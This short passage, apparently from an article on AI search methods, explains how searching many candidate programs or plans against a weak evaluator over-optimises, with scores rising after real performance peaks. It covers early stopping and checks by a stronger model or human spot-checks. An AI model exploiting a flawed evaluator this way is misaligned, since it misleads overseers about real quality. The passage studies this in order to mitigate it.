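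Stopping the search early takes no extra work and avoids the worst over-optimisation. In the experiment with small programs, stopping at 512 candidates would have kept most of the gain available from the poor evaluator. It is hard to know when to stop, because the evaluator's scores keep rising after actual performance peaks. Goel and colleagues relied on a stronger model to judge this. Without a better evaluator, someone has to carry out a sample of the plans at each stage to check whether they still work.
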